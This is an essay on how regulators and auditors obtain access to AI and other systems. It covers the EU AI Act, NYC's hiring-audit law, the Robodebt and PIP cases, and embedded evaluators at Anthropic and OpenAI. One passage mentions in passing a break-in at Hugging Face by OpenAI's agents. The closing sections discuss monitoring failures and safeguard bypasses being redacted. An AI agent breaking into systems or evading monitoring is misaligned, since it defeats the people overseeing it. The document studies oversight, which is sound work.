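The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. It can request access through a programming interface or ask for the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may first talk with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

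*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, goes much further. Under it, the Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't study the tests and prepare for them.

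Using a scoring tool to decide who gets an interview does not by itself subject the tool to this scrutiny. The AI Office could examine the weights of the language model inside the tool, but this would not show how the developer turns the model's output into a score.

### Data protection authorities

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can order an organisation to provide any information they need. They can also carry out data protection audits and obtain access to personal data, premises and computer equipment. Visits must follow national and EU procedural law. The article does not set special conditions for source code. An authority can ban the processing of personal data, and for serious breaches it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

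Italy's data protection authority used such powers against Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group. It inspected how the company's software rated riders and assigned them orders, and in 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million. It also ordered Foodinho to check that its ratings were accurate and did not discriminate.

These powers apply to organisations that process personal data or decide how others process it. A developer that sold the hiring tool as a finished program and never handled applicants' data might not be covered. But if it trained the tool on earlier applicants' interviews, it would be accountable for that use of their data.

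| Who asks | Documents and data | Code or model | Visits and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body, Annex VII | Technical documentation and data sets | Trained model, as a last resort | Access to premises; periodic audits; its own tests |
| Market surveillance authority, Article 74 | Documentation and data sets | Source code, as a last resort | Inspections without notice; samples obtained under a false identity |
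| Fundamental rights body, Article 77 | Information created under the Act, through the authority above | None | Can request tests of a high-risk system |
| AI Office, Article 92 | Information on general-purpose models | Source code, weights and anything employees can access | Evaluations, with outside experts if needed |
| Data protection authority, GDPR Article 58 | All information it needs, including personal data | No separate rule | Audits; access to premises and equipment |

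### Robodebt: an incomplete answer

Robodebt shows how an official check can fail even when the checker asks for the right documents. The scheme often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give them an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so they would appear to have claimed too much.

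The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into the Robodebt scheme in January 2017. The office asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for documents including its legal advice. It made the request under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, which covers ordinary inquiries, rather than section 9, which lets the Ombudsman compel an answer. In *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the office said that evidence at the commission showed the department had withheld certain documents and information.

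One missing document was 2014 advice from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, who had concluded that averaging did not fit the law. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that a senior official had "intentionally misled or attempted to mislead" the Ombudsman, in part by leaving this advice out of the response to the office's first request. The Ombudsman instead received newer advice that supported averaging as a last resort. According to Lawyers Weekly, that advice cited no legislation or case law and was "obviously inconsistent" with the 2014 advice.

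The missing advice only partly explains the outcome. The Ombudsman's staff doubted what the department had told them and, in a draft of their report, questioned whether the scheme was legal. They removed those questions from the final version, which the government then used to defend the scheme, as The New Daily (2023) reported. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the royal commission that he should have referred the department to the appeals tribunal.

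The royal commission found that the decision not to seek or recommend outside legal advice was a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation". According to The Canberra Times, it also found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". The government kept using averaging until November 2019. In total, the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people.

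The Ombudsman already knew about the averaging, so access to the software would not have helped much. The office needed the 2014 advice and someone willing to say publicly that the scheme might be illegal. Even with both, it could only have recommended changes, because an Ombudsman can't order a department to stop.

Misleading the Ombudsman had few consequences for the official. Canberra Daily reports that the NACC found corrupt conduct but did not refer the case for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The royal commission recommended strengthening the Ombudsman's office and other oversight agencies, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The commission also proposed a legal duty for departments to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman.

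### The breast implants nobody tested

A certifier can also fail because it never looks at the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate based on checks by TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

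Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued the certifier, TÜV, in Germany because PIP was insolvent. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what TÜV had been obliged to do.

In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court ruled in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to inspect without notice, examine the devices or read the company's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law firm Bristows notes that the Court left certifiers some discretion, provided they acted with due diligence. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

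A duty to act on evidence protects patients only if someone finds the evidence. A company that warns its staff before each visit can hide the wrong silicone, and a certifier that doesn't read the invoices won't suspect it. The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, but this created no new obligations. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory for many devices. The certifier must now carry one out at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

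Annex VII of the AI Act requires "periodic audits" without specifying how often they must happen or whether the developer should know in advance, and it leaves further tests to the certifier's discretion. A developer of face recognition software could have one version certified and sell another, much as the breast implant maker PIP replaced the approved silicone. The certifier could detect this by buying the software through an ordinary customer and comparing its results with those of the certified version.

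### Staff, skills and missing standards

A regulator also needs people who can understand what a company hands over. The browser company Brave reported in *Europe's Governments Are Failing the GDPR* (2020) that only a handful of national data protection authorities had more than ten technical specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents will take deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide.

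Suppose an authority has six specialists, and a full inspection of one system takes one specialist four months. The team can complete 18 inspections a year. If a paperwork check takes one specialist a week and each works 45 weeks a year, the team can complete 270 paperwork checks. The authority will be tempted to check paperwork instead, although this can miss a system that differs from its documents.

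The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, and member states can let their national authorities do the same. Regulators still pay for inspections that find nothing wrong. Authorities could share some of the work through EU testing facilities, which the Commission can designate under the 2019 product rules.

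Without technical standards, an inspector may have the right documents but no agreed test to apply to them. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no limit on how many transcripts a system may garble. The standards are late, which also creates more work for certifiers, because developers of biometric systems can't assess their own systems without standards or common specifications.

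### Trade agreements that protect source code

Governments have promised each other to limit demands for source code, partly to stop states from forcing foreign companies to reveal secrets in return for access to a market. The exceptions differ in ways that matter to regulators:

- **United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020.** A government may not demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using software. A regulator or court can still demand either for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, if it protects them from unauthorised disclosure.
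- **EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, provisionally applied from 2021.** The ban is not limited to conditions of sale. It does not affect demands by courts, by competition authorities acting against distortions of competition, or by regulators protecting the public's safety online. General exceptions can cover certification procedures.
- **Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, in force since 2018.** The ban covers only mass-market software, and does not apply to critical infrastructure. It has no express exception for investigations, although it forbids only demands made as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use.

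A Canadian regulator investigating bias in an American hiring tool could therefore rely on the North American exception. A law that made every foreign developer submit its code before selling a tool would be much harder to defend. An EU regulator investigating a British hiring tool would have a less certain case, because the EU–UK agreement has no specific exception for discrimination at work. It would probably have to rely on a general exception, and the conditions in Article 74 could help it argue that its request was necessary.

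In 2023, the United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in World Trade Organization talks on digital trade, saying it wanted room to regulate large technology companies. The text negotiators published in 2024 contains no such rule.

### How much should a regulator have to justify?

Requiring regulators to start with documents and tests has practical advantages. An authority can usually compare selection rates for men and women without the code, and its few specialists could spend months reading code that doesn't answer the question. The requirement also gives companies some protection from officials who want their secrets for other reasons, such as helping a domestic competitor.

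But a regulator may not know enough to justify a request. The Ombudsman's office knew to ask for legal advice but could not tell that the answer was incomplete. A company can also dispute whether the regulator has exhausted other means, and applicants may continue to receive faulty scores during the dispute.

The source-code rule in Article 74 works worst when the developer is dishonest. The authority must first try checks based on data and documents that the developer supplied. If the developer has falsified them, the system may pass those checks, and the authority will struggle to show that it needs the source code. Evidence the authority collects itself, by posing as an employer, could help it show that the developer's material is unreliable.

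A regulator should therefore be able to demand early access to records and staff, and to penalise anyone who leaves something out. Emails, internal test results and interviews can show what a company knew, and they rarely require a specialist to spend months on one system. The regulator could keep the stricter conditions for code and weights, but waive the requirement to try other checks first when it has reason to suspect that the company has altered its evidence.

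Regulators could also inspect randomly chosen companies without notice. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, and random inspections would keep companies from assuming that they are safe because nobody has complained. The 2019 product rules already let authorities start investigations on their own initiative, although national law may require a court's approval before they enter a building.

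## What happened when the law required outside audits?

Legislators can spare a regulator some inspections by making companies hire an outside auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires this for hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the yearly audit of any covered tool used to fill jobs in the city must at least test for "disparate impact". In practice, this means calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, which are central to Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

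Besides publishing a summary of the results, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough.

The audit has no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although doing so might break other laws against discrimination. The law's supporters expected publicity to steer applicants away from biased tools and push employers towards fairer ones.

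The guide also gives auditors a lot of freedom over data:

- They should use records of the tool's real use, but may pool records from several employers, even if those employers were filling different kinds of job.
- An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some records of its own or is using the tool for the first time.
- If there are too few records, auditors may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements.
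- They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- They may not guess applicants' sex or ethnicity.

Cen and Alur note that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The required calculations also cover only the tool's output. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 490/510, or 0.96. If the employer interviews only the 100 men and 60 women who score above 80, the ratio for interviews is 0.60. The published summary could include only the first figure, and it would not show which scores recruiters later overruled.

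### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. In the hiring case, an employer that treats the interview score as the most important factor needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software without an audit by stating that its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an applicant can lose a protection because a recruiter is involved in the decision.

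*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reports that civil society groups commenting on the draft rules often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen developers. He said many employers argued that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". The law also covers tools that substantially assist a decision, but applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is exempt.

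*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured how many employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

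These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept its audit results private. It may also have posted the report where the students didn't find it, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't calculate the rate of noncompliance, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

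Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, where these tools may be more or less common.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the common minimum. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80, but could not establish why.

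An employer with a poor result has a financial reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would give applicants evidence for one.

### The developer and the employer each hold part of the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They described the required calculations as fairly simple, but many had trouble getting the data. The law requires the employer to arrange an audit, but the developer often has the records.

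In the hiring case, the developer might store the scores while the employer keeps the records of applicants' sex and ethnicity. An auditor has to match the two, but has a contract only with the employer. The developer can refuse to help, and Local Law 144 doesn't let the city fine it for refusing. One interviewee described the developer as the "adversarial" party and had to press it hard for data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between developers and employers had prevented them from getting data they needed.

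These auditors wanted past scores and the groups applicants belonged to, not access to a model's weights. Searching for hidden flaws would require more than the data they requested. Their accounts come from one side of a commercial dispute, and developers may have had sound privacy reasons for refusing some requests.

Some employers had not recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. Auditors reported that others in the field still inferred sex or ethnicity from names, despite the ban on doing so. One employer with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the US population.

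Auditors who did get records had little guidance on which ones to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". An employer's summary must explain any limit on the data, but a reader without the full records can't tell whether the explanation is true.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record of the earlier results.

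Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, although these were sometimes pooled across employers. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't reflect how the tool treats applicants, so an audit based on them can't detect bias.

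In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them all, it selects 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selects all 50, it selects 90 of 150 women, or 60%, and the ratio rises to 1.20.

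In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this case is unlikely, because it assigns every applicant with missing data to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

Even without such adjustments, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.80. This differs from Wright and colleagues' nine in 386 partly because each audit contains many ratios and counts if any one of them is low. The later study also covered more audits over a longer period. Publication therefore revealed some possible problems, but a low ratio from pooled data doesn't show which employer's applicants were affected.

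### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

So few complaints are poor evidence that employers were complying. The department's guide asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local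 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies published the results. The department had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

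All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking only employers that had at least tried to comply. Its review could find faulty audits, but not employers that had skipped the audit altogether.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could but rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

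Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and in May the city council received a bill for an AI office with its own complaint portal. These measures could make violations easier to find, but employers would still decide whether their tools are covered.

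### The EU's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that need a yearly audit, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its software differently. If a designated company's audit is missing, anyone can see that the company is in breach.

The company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. It usually runs the systems it has built, so the auditors don't have to collect many of the records from a supplier with no obligation to provide them.

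Auditors must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they can't examine something or reach an opinion, they must explain why, so readers can see where the auditors lacked access or evidence. A company whose report isn't positive has a month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must later publish the audit report and its response, but may remove confidential information.

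These auditors must answer a harder question than those in New York. They must judge whether a company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to reduce "systemic risks" such as damage to elections. There is no equivalent of the 0.80 ratio for this, so two competent auditors with the same files could disagree about whether a platform has done enough. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about the right measure among the common obstacles to auditing algorithms, along with restricted data and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

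### Was the problem access, scope or enforcement?

Better access would have improved New York's published audits. If developers had been required to give auditors the scores for each employer's applicants, auditors would have had less reason to use invented data or pooled records from other companies. But an employer that had declared itself exempt would still have had no audit.

The law's scope is a more likely cause of the shortage of audits, although nobody can say how much of the shortage it explains. The city could find out more by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement naming the tool and the reason for any exemption it claims. This would be a small burden for honest employers. Employers that filed nothing would be breaking the law, and an inspector could check the reasons given by watching recruiters use the tool.

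Weak enforcement allowed both problems to continue. The department could have asked some employers that hadn't published an audit how they used their software, but it had little reason to start because it received only two complaints. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. This would spare researchers long searches and stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

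Stricter enforcement alone could also lead more employers to give the score slightly less official weight, so that they no longer need an audit. An employer that complied in full could still keep a tool even if its own audit showed that the tool selected one group half as often as another. The council chose to allow this when it passed the law, and neither auditors nor inspectors can correct it.

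## Can an auditor be independent of the company that grants access?

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools, so an auditor who reports a low impact ratio this year may lose next year's contract. An auditor who wants to look inside a system also often depends on the company for access, and a company that grants it voluntarily can decide who comes in, how long they stay, what they see and what they may publish.

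Researchers who pose as job applicants need nobody's consent, but they see only a system's outputs. The auditors who could learn the most depend on the company for access, so they often have the most to lose by upsetting it. This is true even of evaluators who take no money from the company, because they still need it to grant them access again.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors slant their reports to please a client comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

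They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group of 240 kept the ordinary system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check.
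- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

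Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The researchers had changed what the auditors stood to gain, rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But because they introduced the changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payment could not count on the same result.

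### What carries over to software

A bias audit of a hiring tool resembles a pollution audit in some ways. Many employers need one, many firms can do the calculations, and the result is a number. A city could charge each employer a fee, assign an auditor at random and have a second auditor redo a tenth of the audits.

The second auditor would need its own access to the data, though, because two auditors who work from the same incomplete spreadsheet will get the same wrong ratio. In Gujarat, the engineers took new samples from the chimney. The equivalent for a hiring tool would be a new sample from its logs.

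Honest reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. In Gujarat, plants had to meet legal limits, and the regulator received the reports and could close a plant. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more honest audit there might change little unless applicants sued.

Audits of general-purpose AI models differ more from the Indian case. Any competent laboratory can measure smoke, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and they have different specialities. Assigning evaluators at random might send experts in biological weapons to examine a company's network security. No instrument measures whether the risk from a model is low, so if two evaluators disagree, one of them may be biased, or both may have made a reasonable judgement on limited evidence. A back-check could confirm that an evaluator ran the tests it described, but not that it drew the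 right conclusion.

### When the manufacturer's employees do the checking

Some regulators delegate checks to the company's own staff, who already have access to almost everything. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Some Boeing employees had this authority when the company developed the 737 MAX.

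Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in its final report on the aircraft's certification (2020) that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this result to the FAA.

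The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its FAA representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing employed these representatives and controlled their careers, while the FAA relied on them to object to Boeing's designs.

Outside engineers might not have caught the fault, since key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. But the crashes show that access is of little use to the public if the people who have it are afraid to report what they find. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this role, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The EU's AI Act has no comparable rule for the developer's employees who will assess a hiring tool.

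### The proposal to embed evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers offered outsiders something close to an employee's access. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every company building the most advanced models host a permanent team of outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not its competitors followed. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar offer.

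Amodei argues for letting evaluators sit in on meetings and talk to engineers partly because of a weakness in Anthropic's own reports. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he writes in an essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An evaluator with that access has a better chance of noticing an omission.

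Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors work for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

Krywko reports that under the offer, Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks a proposal that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

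The worry about redactions is reasonable because "proprietary" is a broad category. Information about how long a company trained a model, and on what data, is commercially valuable, but it may also explain why the model behaves badly. Some redactions are hard to object to, though. For example, an evaluator who finds a way past a model's safeguards against helping people make weapons should not publish the method.

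Less than a week after the essay, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published a letter setting out its own conditions. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asks for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's internal assessors
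- direct contact with the board
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialities

Contact with the board would let an evaluator bypass managers who want to launch a product. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to hide a problem by dropping one of them. The coalition is not neutral, since its members include groups that would do this work, but its demands mostly concern evaluators' powers rather than their fees.

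### The dispute over publication

The companies then negotiated with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control. Yet Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

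The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer may be less frank about a rushed launch when a colleague is listening on behalf of management. Barring simultaneous placements would prevent evaluators from comparing companies directly, and the small supply of qualified people would run out sooner.

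A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what a company considers its key secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This leads to arguments over redactions, which a company that controls access is in a strong position to win.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential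 details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic has a practical reason to distinguish between old and new firms, since a newcomer may misread a test or accidentally reveal something dangerous. But the distinction also leaves the evaluators with the least bargaining power the least free to publish. Under OpenAI's rule, readers at least learn that something is missing, though they still can't tell whether it matters.

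### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist for this purpose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

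In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), lists independence among the qualities the company looks for in evaluators, who should neither own shares in nor depend on the company they evaluate.

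METR is more independent than Accenture. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but it has persuaded its own clients to use AI and uses Anthropic's software on a large scale, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI developers. In its August funding update, it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

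Even so, METR has personal ties to the companies. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports these ties, along with METR's reply that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. People in the field told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the work. Both points are probably true, so a strict ban on such ties would probably exclude people who are well suited to auditing.

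### Do embedded auditors go native?

An evaluator with no financial ties to a company may still form social ties with its staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join staff for drinks on Fridays, and then find it "difficult to criticize" people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which auditors gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal.

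The banking precedent partly supports this fear. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised large banks. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and one employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of arriving at a bank. These accounts came from interviews, so they don't show how often capture happened or whether supervisors based elsewhere did better. The supervisors were public employees whom the banks could not dismiss, which suggests that legal independence alone doesn't prevent capture.

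Independence is in tension with Chiodo's own view that auditors mainly need access to people, because auditors who interview engineers for months will almost certainly get to know them. A company could reduce the problem by admitting teams for a fixed period and rotating their members. Auditors could also split the work, with one group gathering evidence on site and a second group, which has never met the staff, writing the conclusions. The second group would be less friendly with the company but also less able to tell a serious problem from untidy documentation.

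### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate these pressures, because METR has repeatedly seen material that its readers could not. In a pilot review in October 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that its assessment relied on, but could not publish the answers. In a review published in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR had beyond the public report: five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced its conclusions.

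This second review also affected the company's report. METR (2026) says on its summary page that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with changes that METR's updated review had taken into account. METR published both versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed.

Readers have to trust evaluators who say that redactions don't matter. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a staff member, listed what had been cut, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that the cuts had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that the evaluation was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

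Redactions could still change how safe a company looks. Suppose a company says in its public report that it monitors its models closely, but removes examples of the monitoring failing that appear in the full version. Someone who reads only the public report will be more reassured than an evaluator who has read both. The company may have a good reason for the cut, since the examples might help someone evade the monitoring. But the public can learn that the full version is less reassuring only if the evaluator is free to say so.

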